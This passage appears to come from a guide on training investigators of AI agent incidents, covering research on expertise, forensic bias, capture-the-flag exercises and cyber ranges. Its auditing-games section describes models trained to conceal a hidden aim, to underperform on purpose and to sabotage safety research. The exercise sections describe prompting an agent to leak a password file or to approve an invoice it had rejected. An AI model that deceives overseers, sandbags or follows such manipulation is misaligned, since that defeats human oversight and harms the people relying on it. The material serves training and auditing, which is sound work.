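Feedback may be the hardest condition to meet. A responder who wrongly dismisses an alert usually hears nothing more about it and may take the silence as confirmation. OpenAI's on-call staff advised on 27 June that an evaluation need not stop, and the company took more than three weeks to connect that evaluation to the attack on Hugging Face. Investigators may never find out for certain whether a report was correct, because experts who read the same transcript often disagree about where the failure began. If colleagues accept the report,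 the investigator learns that they found it persuasive, but it could still be wrong.

Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, which infected them and made his predictions come true. An investigator could make a similar mistake by asking a model, "Did you delete the file because the wiki page misled you?" The investigator would learn very little from a yes, because the question suggested that answer.

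Professionals often have real skill in some parts of their job and none in others, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. Auditors, for instance, may be good with hard data such as unpaid invoices and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Investigators of agent incidents will probably have a similar mixture:

| Part of the work | Are the cues regular? | Is there practice with feedback? | Reasonable use of intuition |
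|---|---|---|---|
| Reading system logs and building a timeline | Mostly | Yes, since a second log often confirms or refutes a guess | Rely on it for speed, then confirm |
| Triaging alerts about agents | Partly; "normal" changes with each model and task | Plenty of practice, but little feedback on dismissed alerts | Trust a feeling that something is wrong more than a feeling that all is well |
| Explaining why a model chose an action | Weakly, and differently for each model | Little, unless the investigator runs replays | Treat it as one explanation to test |

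Where cues are weak, a fixed rule often does better than an expert. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies that compared expert judgement with simple formulas, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology. The formulas were more accurate in 63 studies and the experts in eight, with no difference in the other 65. Much of the formulas' advantage came from being consistent, while people often judge the same case differently on different days. This supports fixed rules such as OpenAI's new 30-minute limit for responding to severe alerts.

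Intuition is still valuable for noticing that a case doesn't fit any familiar pattern. Kahneman and Klein consider this a mark of real expertise. They give the example of physicians who realise that a patient's symptoms match no common diagnosis and start a deliberate search. New kinds of agent failure keep appearing, so recognising an unfamiliar case may be more useful than making a quick diagnosis.

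### How much practice explains

The psychologist Anders Ericsson argued that people become experts through deliberate practice, structured activities designed specifically to improve performance. In a 1993 study, he and his colleagues asked violinists how much they had practised. By age 20, the best group had averaged more than 10,000 hours, compared with about 7,800 for the good violinists and 4,600 for the least accomplished. They concluded that differences in practice largely account for differences in performance.

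Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald (2014), in *Deliberate Practice and Performance*, tested this claim with a meta-analysis, a statistical combination of earlier results. It covered 88 studies and 11,135 people. The average correlation between hours of practice and performance was 0.35. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the differences between people that one measure can account for, so practice explained about 12% of the variation in performance (0.35² ≈ 0.12). The researchers later corrected their figures slightly, as Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald (2020) report in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*:

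| Field | Results combined in 2014 | Variation explained, as first published | Corrected figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 11 | 26% | 24% |
| Music | 28 | 21% | 23% |
| Sports | 60 | 18% | 20% |
| Education | 51 | 4% | 5% |
| Professions | 7 | Less than 1% | 1% |
| All fields | 157 | 12% | 14% |

The figure for professions comes from only seven results and 321 people, so it is less alarming for course designers than it looks. The pattern for predictability rests on more data. In the original analysis, practice explained 24% of the variation in performance in highly predictable activities such as running, and 4% in unpredictable ones such as handling an aviation emergency, which agent incidents more closely resemble.

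Ericsson and Harwell (2019), in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*, replied that most of these studies had not measured deliberate practice. Their definition requires a qualified teacher to assess the individual trainee, set a goal the trainee can picture, and provide an exercise with immediate feedback. The trainee must attempt the exercise repeatedly. They call self-directed work on one's weaknesses "purposeful practice" and just doing the job "naive practice". Ericsson (2020), in *Given that the detailed original criteria for deliberate practice have not changed*, objected that the meta-analysis had counted attending lectures as deliberate practice.

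Ericsson and Harwell kept only the results that met their criteria for deliberate or purposeful practice, and found that practice explained 29% of the variation. This rose to 61% after they corrected for measurement error. They reasoned that people remember their practice hours imperfectly, and that noisy measurements make a real relationship look weaker.

Hambrick and colleagues answer that Ericsson's definition has shifted. In an earlier commentary, Ericsson rejected 87 of the 88 studies, including some he had cited as evidence for deliberate practice and a few of his own. The strict definition is also hard to test. *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance* (2019), which repeats the violinist study, reports finding no earlier study that counted only activities designed by a teacher, and the 1993 study seems not to have done so either. The true share probably depends heavily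 on the field and on what counts as practice, so neither 14% nor 61% is a safe estimate for investigators.

Both sides of the dispute accept that training improves people, sometimes enormously, but they disagree about why some people are better than others. In an early study by Ericsson, one student went from remembering 7 random digits to 79 after more than 200 hours of training. If one trainee needs 50 hours to learn to read transcripts well and another needs 150, training has worked for both, but you can't tell from their hours which of them is better now. Chess players vary even more. In one sample, the practice that players reported needing to reach master level ranged from 3,016 to 23,608 hours, a nearly eightfold difference.

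A training programme should therefore certify people on what they can do, not on hours of attendance or years in the job. Ericsson's criteria are useful for designing training, however much of expertise they explain. Ordinary incident work doesn't meet most of them, because nobody chooses the next incident to suit a trainee's weaknesses, and the trainee can't repeat an incident.

### Experienced examiners also make mistakes

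Digital forensics, the examination of computers and phones for evidence, is one of the established professions closest to investigating agents. Nina Sunde and Itiel Dror gave 53 examiners from eight countries the same evidence file, resembling the contents of an ordinary work computer, and told them that somebody had leaked confidential information. According to Forensic Magazine's *Study Suggests Digital Forensic Experts are Prone to Bias*, a control group received only this scenario, while the other groups also received background suggesting strong guilt (the suspect had confessed), weak guilt (the suspect had sided with the workers in a wage dispute) or innocence.

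The researchers had chosen 11 traces in the file, such as emails and chat messages. None were complex, but nobody found all 11, and 26% of the examiners found four or fewer. Those whose background suggested innocence found the fewest. The weak-guilt group found significantly more, and Sunde and Dror think the ambiguous story made that group look harder. The strong-guilt group did about as well as the control group. People may also see less need to search thoroughly when they believe a suspect has already confessed.

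Examiners also disagreed with others who had received the same story. The highest agreement score in any group was 0.51, on a measure where 0.80 or more is strong and anything below 0.667 is inadequate. Controlling the background information would therefore remove only part of the problem.

The experiment probably makes the profession look somewhat worse than it is. The examiners had to work alone, according to Criminal Legal News, whereas many real laboratories have a second person check the findings. The size of each effect is also uncertain because the 53 participants were split into four groups. But other research has found effects in the same direction. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025) summarises an early study in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgements after hearing that the suspect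 had confessed or had a verified alibi. A systematic review cited in *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* (2025) found such effects in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines.

A larger test of digital examiners was less informative. *Results from a Black-Box Study for Digital Forensic Examiners* (Guttman, Laamanen and colleagues, 2022) describes two mock cases that NIST offered to anyone working in the field, each with 24 multiple-choice questions. According to Forensic Resources' *Results from a black box study for digital forensic examiners*, only 77 of the 394 people who registered for the phone case finished it, and only 102 of 450 finished the hard-drive case. Scores varied widely. Forensic Resources reports that completing a certification programme was the only factor associated with higher scores, but NIST warns that the samples were too small for meaningful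 conclusions about individuals. A correlation also would not show that certification made people better, since better examiners may be the ones who seek it.

Sunde and Dror recommend that examiners receive only the background they need for the task, and that laboratories slip fake cases with known answers into ordinary work to test examiners' performance. A related method, Linear Sequential Unmasking-Expanded, controls the order in which an examiner sees information. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* (2024) explains that the examiner forms an opinion from the evidence itself before seeing any relevant background, and starts with whatever is most objective, most relevant and least likely to bias them.

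An investigator of an agent incident could start with the cloud and network logs and write down what happened, then read the tool-call log, the chain of thought, and finally the agent's final message and the engineering team's theory. This order makes a huge record harder to search, because the investigator starts without the agent's reasoning, which often shows which of ten thousand events are worth examining. A team could split the work, with one person reading the logs without the agent's account and another reading everything.

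Some background can't be withheld from responders. Those on 27 June needed to know that the suspicious traffic came from a test of hacking ability, but knowing this may have made the traffic look harmless. The practical remedy is to write down what the evidence would suggest without the reassuring fact, then check whether that fact explains all the evidence.

### Designing a course for investigators

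This research suggests that a course should provide what the job lacks, namely more cases, faster feedback and a known answer to each case. Most of the evidence comes from other professions, so the proposals below are reasonable inferences that course designers should test on their own trainees.

A case library is the most direct substitute for years on call. Bellotti (2024), in *Triage with Mental Models*, argues that engineers can deliberately build the mental models that experts acquire through experience, partly by drawing them out of colleagues. Each case should preserve the evidence in the order it arrived, the explanations that investigators wrongly favoured, and an interview, in the style of a cognitive task analysis, about what the investigators noticed. Most of this is missing from a tidy final report. Each case should also record the AI model's name and version, so that instructors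 can retire lessons about that model's habits and keep lessons about logs and permissions.

Trainees should commit to a prediction before they learn the outcome, because people who know how an incident ended easily believe they would have seen it coming. An instructor using the bookshop case could hand over the transcript up to the moment when the agent chose a database, then ask for a list of possible explanations, a probability for each, and the next record the trainee would request. The July 2026 incident is now so well known that it works poorly for this exercise unless the instructor disguises it. Instructors should also mark the reasoning separately from the result, because a trainee can make a sound decision on the available evidence and still be unlucky.

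Feedback should follow within minutes and address specific choices, such as failing to request a particular record or dropping an explanation too early. Feedback on just three tasks seemed to help the programmers in the silent-defect experiment. Real incidents seldom have an answer certain enough for this kind of feedback, which is the main reason to practise on systems with planted faults.

Training cases need to vary in a planned way. Three cases in which an agent deletes a database, each with a different cause, teach trainees not to diagnose from the symptom. Running the same fault with several models shows them which cues still apply when the model changes. Some cases should be false alarms, or trainees will learn to expect a fault in every case.

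Before handing in a finding, trainees can use a version of Klein's premortem. In the original, members of a project team imagine that their plan has failed disastrously, spend two minutes writing down why, and then read out their reasons in turn, starting with the leader. An investigation team would imagine that someone has proved its finding wrong. The exercise makes it acceptable to voice doubts that people tend to suppress once a group has settled on an answer.

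Trainees also need supervised work on real cases, since exercises rarely reproduce missing logs, anxious managers or a supplier who won't answer. The supervisor should ask for the trainee's view before giving their own, because otherwise the trainee mostly learns to agree. If the trainee works through the evidence separately, the team also gets an independent second reading. Months later, when new evidence has confirmed or overturned the findings, the supervisor and trainee should review the trainee's notes together, because that may be the only feedback either gets on a real case.

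## Practising on systems with planted faults

Teachers of web security have long had students practise on websites that are insecure on purpose. WebGoat, Damn Vulnerable Web Application and Juice Shop are free examples. Juice Shop looks like an ordinary online shop, but its developers deliberately left many known flaws in it. A student runs a private copy, which puts nobody's real data at risk, and gets a task, such as opening a page that only an administrator should see. In capture-the-flag exercises, a successful attack reveals a hidden string of characters (the flag), which the student submits as proof. Students who get stuck can read a step-by-step walkthrough. They also find out at once whether they have succeeded, which investigators of real incidents rarely do.

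### Agents with deliberate weaknesses

Developers have since built the same kind of practice system around AI agents. One is FinBot, from OWASP, the non-profit behind WebGoat and Juice Shop. OWASP's *FinBot Agentic AI Capture The Flag (CTF) Application* calls it the "Juice Shop for Agentic AI". FinBot simulates a company that pays suppliers. Its agents sign up suppliers, look for fraud, process invoices and send messages, according to OWASP's *FinBot CTF Is Live*. *OWASP FinBot Lab* (Oakley and Modalavalasa, 2026), the slides for a workshop of two 90-minute sessions, lists six agents and five tool servers. The servers are programs the agents use to store documents, make payments, send email, run system commands and calculate tax.

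Santhanalakshmi Ganesan's *Damn Vulnerable MCP Server* supplies only the flawed tools. Learners connect their own AI client to them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to tools. The project has ten challenges, of which three are easy, four medium and three hard. One involves a tool with more access than it needs, and another involves a tool whose definition changes after the user has installed it.

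GitHub's *Hack the AI agent* describes the fourth season of the Secure Code Game, a free course featuring a flawed coding assistant called ProdBot. ProdBot gains abilities over five levels, starting with only the ability to run commands in a restricted workspace. Later it can browse a simulated web, use outside tools, run plugins and remember earlier sessions, and by the last level it consists of six specialised agents. The season takes about two hours and requires no coding experience. More than 10,000 developers had played the game by the time GitHub released this season.

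| System | What the learner sees | What the learner does | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinBot | The web pages that a supplier or administrator would use | Submits invoices and documents, sends requests, watches how the agents respond | The intended failure occurs, for example an agent discloses its confidential approval rules; each exercise earns points |
| Damn Vulnerable MCP Server | A set of tools connected to the learner's own AI client | Looks for the flaw and makes it cause harm | The result matches a written solution guide |
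| ProdBot | A text window in which to type requests | Persuades the assistant to do something it should refuse | The assistant reveals the contents of a password file |

Learners succeed at these tasks by causing a failure themselves, so they never have to work out what caused it. In the FinBot workshop, five of the six exercises are attacks, worth 800 of the 950 points. In the sixth, participants set up a filter that can block an agent's action before it happens. No exercise involves explaining a failure from records.

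Attack practice is still useful preparation. People who have seen an agent obey instructions hidden in a document know to look for such instructions later. One FinBot exercise also teaches the habit of changing one thing at a time. Participants submit a large invoice with a plain description and see the agent reject it, then get it to approve the same amount from the same supplier by changing only the description. But people who have practised only attacks may be too quick to suspect an attacker, when ordinary malfunction is often the more likely cause.

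### Exercises that start from records

Ordinary computer security has many exercises in which learners investigate an incident after it has happened. In one case in CyberDefenders' *Blue Team Labs*, learners reconstruct a data theft from memory, disk, network and log evidence. The DFIR Report, which publishes intrusion cases, runs contests in which competitors answer more than 20 questions about a single case. AI systems have begun to appear in such contests. Benjamin Taylor's *Holmes CTF* describes a 2025 contest with 7,085 teams in which one question was exactly when an AI assistant had leaked information.

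TryHackMe's *The Agent That Went Rogue* is a 45-minute exercise based on the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Learners get invented records from six sources, containing 279 events that represent the roughly 17,600 in the real attack. They first find the moment when the agent began running code on a production system, and later separate real damage from blocked attempts. They also learn to attribute each public claim about the incident to the company that made it.

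This is close to what an investigator does, but the exercise mostly covers what the agent did and in what order, with little on why it did it. TryHackMe also presents the agent as wanting the test's reference solutions, which the outside investigators' better-supported account contradicts, so trainees could finish the exercise believing the wrong explanation. The cause is much less open to dispute when the instructor plants the fault.

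### Auditing games

Auditing games are the closest existing test of whether people can find out why a model misbehaves. One team trains a flaw into a model, and another team tries to find it without knowing what it is.

Anthropic's researchers ran such a game for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025). They trained a version of Claude to seek high scores from the automated graders that developers use in training, even when this conflicted with what people wanted. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, the researchers taught the model that these graders had 52 biases, all invented, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes even when it didn't suit the dish. They then trained the model to conceal its aim when questioned.

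Four teams investigated the model. Three had its weights and samples of its training data, and all three discovered the aim. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it failed despite extensive efforts. Marks told VentureBeat that audits like these took teams a few days. Only one team had restricted access, so the result can't fully separate the effect of access from the effect of skill. But fuller access also helped the outside investigators of the July 2026 incident.

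Later games have varied what is hidden and how hard it is to find:

- Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, gave auditors at the UK AI Security Institute five models. Two of them deliberately did worse on tests than they could.
- Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, mixed two benign models with three that sabotaged Anthropic's work but had no training in hiding it.
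- Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, planted faults in research projects instead of models. A researcher carried out ten AI safety experiments honestly, then repeated nine of them in ways meant to produce a misleading result. Auditors got the report, code and logs of one project at a time and had to decide whether it was sabotaged and how.

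| Game | Auditors and time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | Four teams, a few days | Three teams found the hidden aim |
| Taylor and colleagues | One team of three or four people; 160 person-hours, then 80 more with permission to retrain the models | Right about one model in five, then two in five |
| Treutlein and colleagues | One researcher with an automated auditor, two hours | Right about all five models |
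| Shenoy and colleagues | 25 people, 104 audits of 90 minutes each | Full identification of a planted fault in 17% of opportunities |

The auditors in the research game also had trouble telling sabotaged projects from honest ones, even though they could rerun the experiments and use AI assistants. In a random pair of audits, one of each kind, the auditor of the sabotaged project was more suspicious 59% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

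False alarms were the main problem for Taylor and colleagues. Before they could retrain the models, the auditors rated all three benign ones more than 90% likely to be underperforming on purpose. Two of these had harmless quirks, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages, which the opposing team had added as distractions. The auditors wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the two underperformers. Retraining exposed Cedar and helped to clear one benign model, but the auditors became less suspicious of the other underperformer and missed it. They ran out of time before they could retrain one of the benign models, or retrain the second underperformer on the hacking task where it held back. Later analysis suggested that retraining would probably have corrected their mistakes about both models, so the order in which they ran their tests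 mattered.

In the game that the auditor won, the automated system produced about 2,100 transcripts, but its summary reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The researcher found the other two by reading the transcripts with the highest scores for worrying behaviour, evidence that had been lost among many milder problems in the summaries. This is a good reason to teach trainees to read the original transcripts, though the saboteurs' openness made the task much easier than in the other games.

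People also stop looking too soon. In one project that Shenoy and colleagues used, four of five auditors fully identified one of three serious faults and the fifth partially identified it, but nobody found the other two. Auditors also sometimes abandoned correct answers. Of 22 full identifications after 30 minutes, only 13 were still complete after 90 minutes, although inconsistent grading may explain part of the drop.

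Auditors did not visibly improve with practice, which is the most discouraging result for course designers. They learned the true answer after each audit, and some did as many as ten. The evidence is weak because many people did only a few audits and the projects varied in difficulty. Still, the result differs from that of the silent-defect experiment, where programmers improved after feedback. Checking a short program may be easier to learn than checking a whole research project, or trainees may need someone to go through their reasoning with them as well as give them the answer.

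Auditing games are also hard to reuse, because a person who knows the answer can't play the same one again. Bricken and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, add that recruiting enough expert auditors for reliable statistics is nearly impossible. They instead had AI agents play the game in which the model has a hidden aim. A single agent succeeded in 13% of attempts, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%.

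Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, released 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or inventing citations. They built the collection to compare auditing tools, but instructors could use it as practice cases for trainees who have not read the published list of behaviours. How hard a fault is to find can depend on how it was trained into the model. AI investigators identified the same 14 behaviours 51.3% of the time on average with the training method that made them easiest to find, and 22.2% with the one that made them hardest.

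### Turning a vulnerable agent into an investigation

An instructor can turn an attack exercise into an investigation by running the system in advance and giving trainees only the records. Suppose the instructor alters the payment tool on a system like FinBot so that it sometimes reports a timeout when the payment has gone through. The agent tries again, and a supplier receives €4,800 twice, with no attacker involved.

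The instructor first writes down the answer. The planted fault is the false timeout. Two contributing factors are that the agent did not check the account before trying again and that the tool had no protection against duplicate payments. The answer should also list the records that prove each point.

The instructor then tests whether the fault causes the harm by running the same task 20 times with the fault and 20 times without it. If the supplier gets paid twice in 13 of the runs with the fault and none of the runs without it, the answer is sound. If double payments are equally common in both sets, something else is causing them and the answer is wrong. Shenoy and colleagues did not rerun tasks this way for each of their faults, so they can't be sure how much each one changed the results.

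The instructor then picks one harmful run and saves all the records from it, including every agent's transcript, the tool-call logs, the bank ledger, the approval log, the system prompts, and the model's version and settings. Trainees also need an isolated copy of the system for replays.

Besides deleting the solution guide, the instructor should look for anything else that gives away the fault, such as a configuration setting, a comment in the code, a folder name, a scoring message or the instructor's own login. Public walkthroughs can also reveal the answer, so the instructor should change names and amounts too. These changes must not remove real evidence. A colleague can check the case twice, first by trying to guess the fault from leftover clues alone, then by trying to prove it from the records.

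The instructor then adds irrelevant anomalies. For example, an accountant mistypes a password three times, the email server is slow, and the supplier changed its bank details a week earlier. Each should be a plausible cause that trainees can rule out. Here, the ledger shows that both payments went to the correct account, so the change of bank details was harmless. Taylor and colleagues had a referee check that their benign models showed no signs of real misbehaviour, and a second instructor can similarly check that these anomalies are irrelevant.

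Trainees receive the records and the complaint from the company's accounts department, and must submit a timeline, a cause and a confidence level. The form that Shenoy and colleagues gave their auditors is a good model. After every 30 minutes of work, auditors estimated the probability of sabotage and listed five specific guesses, each with a proposed fix and its own probability. Requiring a fix discourages vague answers, because a guess earned full credit only if its fix would have solved the problem.

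| What the trainee submits | Weak answer | Strong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline | The agent paid the invoice twice on Tuesday | Payments at 10:14 and 10:15 UTC, each matched between the ledger and the tool-call log |
| Cause | The agent got confused | The tool reported a failure after a successful payment; the fix is to correct that response and reject duplicate payments |
| Confidence | Certain | 90% for the false timeout, which replays support; 50% for the idea that a deadline in the system prompt discouraged the agent from checking |

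Afterwards the instructor shows trainees the answer next to a run without the fault, and goes through their earlier submissions to see when they adopted or dropped the right explanation. Having several people work separately before they compare notes may also help. In the data from Shenoy and colleagues, three 30-minute reports by different people together earned 39.0% of the available credit for serious faults, compared with 25.2% for one person's 90-minute report. This calculation assumes that the group could tell which of its guesses were right, a skill that also needs practice.

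### What studies of capture-the-flag teaching show

Vykopal, Švábenský and Chang (2020), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Using Capture the Flag Games in University Courses*, studied 37 students in an introductory security course in Singapore. The students had more than three weeks for each of two homework assignments, which contained 23 challenges in total. Their capture-the-flag scores, including optional bonus challenges, had a correlation of 0.50 with their marks for the rest of the course, so the scores accounted for about a quarter of the variation in those marks.

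Without the bonus challenges, the correlation was only 0.31. One likely reason is that the median student got full marks on the compulsory challenges, since hints carried no penalty and students had plenty of time. A submitted flag shows that a student solved the challenge, but not how much help they needed. Vykopal and colleagues recommend recording how students work through a challenge as well as whether they solve it.

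Hints often failed to help students solve challenges quickly. The median time from seeing a hint to solving the challenge was under an hour for only 7 of 19 challenges, and for some it was a day or more. Earlier research reviewed by Vykopal and colleagues found that working without guidance suits advanced learners but is highly ineffective for beginners, who miss important lessons and take longer to learn each concept. New investigators should therefore start with guided cases and move to unguided ones later.

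Other studies report encouraging results but measure learning loosely. *Beyond the Flag* (2026), a review of such contests in schools, cites one programme in which students completed an average of more than 70% of tasks successfully, and a series of camps after which over 90% of students reported a better understanding of cybersecurity. Neither figure shows how much the same students would have learned from ordinary lessons. The evidence for training agent investigators is also indirect, because the contests mostly involved conventional security skills such as cryptography and network analysis.

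Copying is a problem wherever a single string proves success. Twice in the Singapore course, a student submitted the correct flag for a challenge that was still locked. A 12-day contest gave each player their own version of a task, but 14% of teams still submitted at least one shared flag. AI makes the problem worse. *Breaking BOTS*, a Chaos Computer Club conference talk, shows publicly available models quickly solving challenges in contests for defenders, and according to its abstract, organisers can't detect them. Trainees who cheat in practice mostly harm their own learning, but a score from an unsupervised contest is poor evidence for a certificate.

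### Planted faults are tidier than real ones

Real incidents are messier than any of these exercises. TryHackMe acknowledges that its records sit in one folder with matching timestamps, whereas real responders would first have to align the timestamps and decide which sources matter. A planted fault also has a known cause, while experts who read the same real transcript often disagree about where things went wrong. Trainees also usually know that there is a fault to find.

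Planted faults may be easier or harder to find than accidental ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that deliberate training alters a small and fairly readable part of a model, which may make a planted behaviour easier to find. Taylor and colleagues point out that their underperforming models may have been harder to catch than models that underperform by accident, partly because models trained directly to underperform need not reveal a plan in their chain of thought. The saboteur in the research game was also trying to mislead the auditors, which an ordinary malfunction does not do. Success rates in these games are therefore not estimates of how often investigators would solve real incidents.

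Trainees can also learn bad habits if too many of their practice cases contain a fault. The auditors in the research game knew that about half the projects were sabotaged. They rated sabotage at least 50% likely in 55% of their audits of sabotaged projects and 35% of their audits of honest ones. If they reviewed 10,000 projects at the same rates and only 100 were sabotaged, they would flag about 55 sabotaged projects and 3,430 honest ones, so only 1.6% of their alarms would be correct. Someone who will later triage real alerts needs many practice cases in which nothing is wrong.

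Instructors can add much of the missing mess. They can set one server's clock an hour wrong, delete a log as if it had expired, or give a failure two causes that do harm only in combination. They can't easily reproduce the confusion of many people working at once, which team exercises on full networks reproduce better. Some cases should also include a question that can't be answered from the surviving records. In the double-payment case, the instructor could withhold the agent's chain of thought and the copy of the system, then ask why the agent did not check the account. The correct answer would be that the evidence does not show why, and trainees should lose marks for a confident explanation.

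## Cyber ranges, tabletop exercises and live drills

Most incidents involve several people with different jobs, so responders also need to practise as a team. They can practise attack, defence and investigation on a cyber range, which is an isolated replica of a computer network. A tabletop exercise is cheaper because the team only talks through its response to an invented incident. In a live drill, staff respond to a harmless test or a deliberate failure in their real systems.

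### How a range exercise runs

*T1GER* (Glas, Kersten and colleagues, 2026) traces cyber ranges to the military of the late 2000s, which modelled them on shooting ranges. The largest British military exercise of this kind is Defence Cyber Marvel, which the UK Ministry of Defence last ran from 9 to 13 February 2026. That exercise had over 2,500 participants from 29 countries, up to 40 defending teams and more than 5,000 virtual machines, according to Garside's *Elastic on Defence Cyber Marvel 2026*. Garside works for Elastic, which supplied the monitoring software.

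In the scenario, each defending team (a "blue team") protected military systems during a worsening regional crisis. The teams worked mostly on a replica of a deployed military network, and from the second day they also defended a host nation's network. Attackers ("red teams") tried to break in. Referees (the "white team") scored each blue team on keeping its systems available, detecting attacks, reporting them well and restoring what the attackers had damaged. Because availability counted, a team couldn't do well just by switching everything off. More than 600 people worked from a control centre in Singapore, while the blue teams connected from their own locations.

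A replica network has unrealistically little traffic unless something imitates its ordinary users. *AgentCyTE* (Rodriguez, Acosta and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario builder whose scripts send text, pictures, audio and video between machines, either steadily or in bursts. It can also run a script at a set time, for instance to switch off a firewall an hour into the exercise. A range for agent incidents should also include harmless agents doing routine work, so that trainees don't learn to treat all automated activity as hostile.

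Organisers also adjust the difficulty. Elastic's software can block many attacks automatically, so the organisers limited it to raising alerts and turned off a feature that finds most of the attackers' hidden programs. They restored its full capabilities near the end, once the red teams had a strong foothold.

Defenders could ask an AI assistant to explain an alert or help draft a report. The referees had their own AI tool, which compared each team's reports with the scenario's list of events and the scoring criteria. Garside says the tool made scores more consistent, but reports no comparison with referees working without it.

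In the review afterwards, organisers can show the teams what the attackers did and when, and teams can compare this with what they noticed. In a meta-analysis, Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found that properly conducted debriefs improve performance by roughly 20% to 25%, although their figure is for debriefs in general, not cyber ranges.

### How a tabletop exercise runs

In a tabletop exercise, a facilitator hands out "injects", prewritten messages that advance the scenario, such as an email from a worried customer or a news report of a data leak. The participants play roles, decide what to do and explain why. In *Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises*, Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues (2024) note that organisers deliberately give participants too much information, to imitate the stress of an emergency.

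In 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran two tabletop exercises on AI incidents with companies, government bodies and international partners. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the exercises explored what information participants should share, how companies respond to an AI incident with several stages, and where existing plans fall short. The lessons contributed to a playbook for working together on AI security incidents, and the second exercise tested a draft of it with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. Testing a plan is probably the best use of a tabletop, since people who try to follow a draft soon find what is missing from it, such as whom to call.

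In-Q-Tel's version takes only 60 minutes and needs no attacker. In the sample scenario Brennen describes, a data scientist discovers bias in a tool for detecting deepfakes while others are relying on it to judge a video with grave geopolitical consequences. Participants practise deciding what to do with a system before anyone can fully explain its fault.

The main weakness of tabletop exercises is that participants only describe what they would do. Someone can say "we would suspend the agent" without knowing how to suspend it or whether they are allowed to. Vykopal and colleagues suggest having participants carry out simulated actions instead. Teams on the free INJECT Exercise Platform do this by using imitation tools and answering emails from fictional colleagues and customers, and the platform logs every action.

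These logs contain useful information about how a team performs. In *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises*, Borchers, Švábenský and colleagues (2026) used the emails and logs of 23 student teams to predict which of up to 18 tasks each team would complete. Given a random completed task and a random missed one, their best model rated the completed one as more likely about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The logs don't include what teammates said aloud, so an observer still has to record that.

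### Live drills

Site reliability engineers, who keep large online services running, have long practised handling failures in their own systems. At Google they play "Wheel of Misfortune", in which one engineer acts as game master and picks an outage, often a real one from the past. A colleague plays the person on call and says what they would check, and the game master tells them what they would see. The game doesn't disrupt any systems, so it is a tabletop exercise for a small technical team, based on the team's own systems and history.

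In Google's disaster tests, staff deliberately disable part of a real service, or act as though an office or data centre has become unreachable, to find out whether the backups work and people cope. Such tests need a limit on how much can go wrong, a quick way to undo the change and somebody with the authority to stop the test.

For agent incidents, a team could start with smaller drills, such as sending a harmless test alert at night or asking the person on call to pause an unimportant agent and confirm that it has stopped. SANS urges companies to ask when they last replaced every password and access key "for real rather than on paper". A team that has planned two hours for this may discover during a drill that a forgotten program stops working when its key changes.

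The formats complement one another:

| Skill | Cyber range | Tabletop exercise | Live drill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-on evidence work | Trains it well if trainees have to search realistic logs | Hardly trains it, because the facilitator supplies the facts | Trains people on their real tools, but only with small, safe events |
| Coordination | Trains it within the technical team | Trains it across departments and companies | Shows whether the right people answer |
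| Authority to stop a system | Trains the technical steps, but stopping a replica costs nothing | Shows who believes they have the authority | Shows whether they really have it and whether the system stops |
| Communication | Trains incident reports | Trains difficult conversations with managers, customers and suppliers | Tests contact lists and paging, but seldom involves outsiders |

None of these formats reproduces the pressure of a real decision with large losses at stake. Organisers can combine them to fill some of the gaps. Route Fifty's *How cyber ranges can help build trust in AI* (2026) reports on a conference where Dan Waddell of IBM suggested giving executives and technical staff separate AI exercises before putting them together.

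### What studies of these exercises measure

Trainers often use the Kirkpatrick model to classify evaluations by whether they measure participants' satisfaction with the training, what they learned, changes in their behaviour at work or results for the organisation. *Design, Facilitation, and Evaluation of Tabletop Exercises for Prehospital Mass Casualty Preparedness*, a 2026 emergency medicine review, applies this model to a literature it describes as scattered.

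Little has been published on tabletop exercises in computing. Vykopal and colleagues screened 140 papers and found 14 relevant ones. Only three of these covered how to assess participants, and only one offered a structured method, in which observers score qualities such as timeliness and accuracy. Six papers evaluated the exercise itself, mostly through discussions and surveys, and none reported a specific research method. These papers therefore can't establish whether tabletop exercises improve incident response.

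The evidence on knowledge is better, especially from ranges. In *Complex yet attainable*, Glas, Messmann and Pernul (2024) tested 89 beginners immediately before and after an exercise on attacks against an industrial network. The share of correct answers rose by 18 to 33 percentage points across five subjects. These increases are large, but the test had only three questions per subject, and the study had no untrained comparison group or later test. Participants who worked in teams scored 21.5 out of 24 on the practical tasks, compared with 16.2 for those who worked alone, yet they learned more in only one subject. The researchers think teammates corrected one another before submitting answers. A team may therefore score well even if one of its members has learned little.

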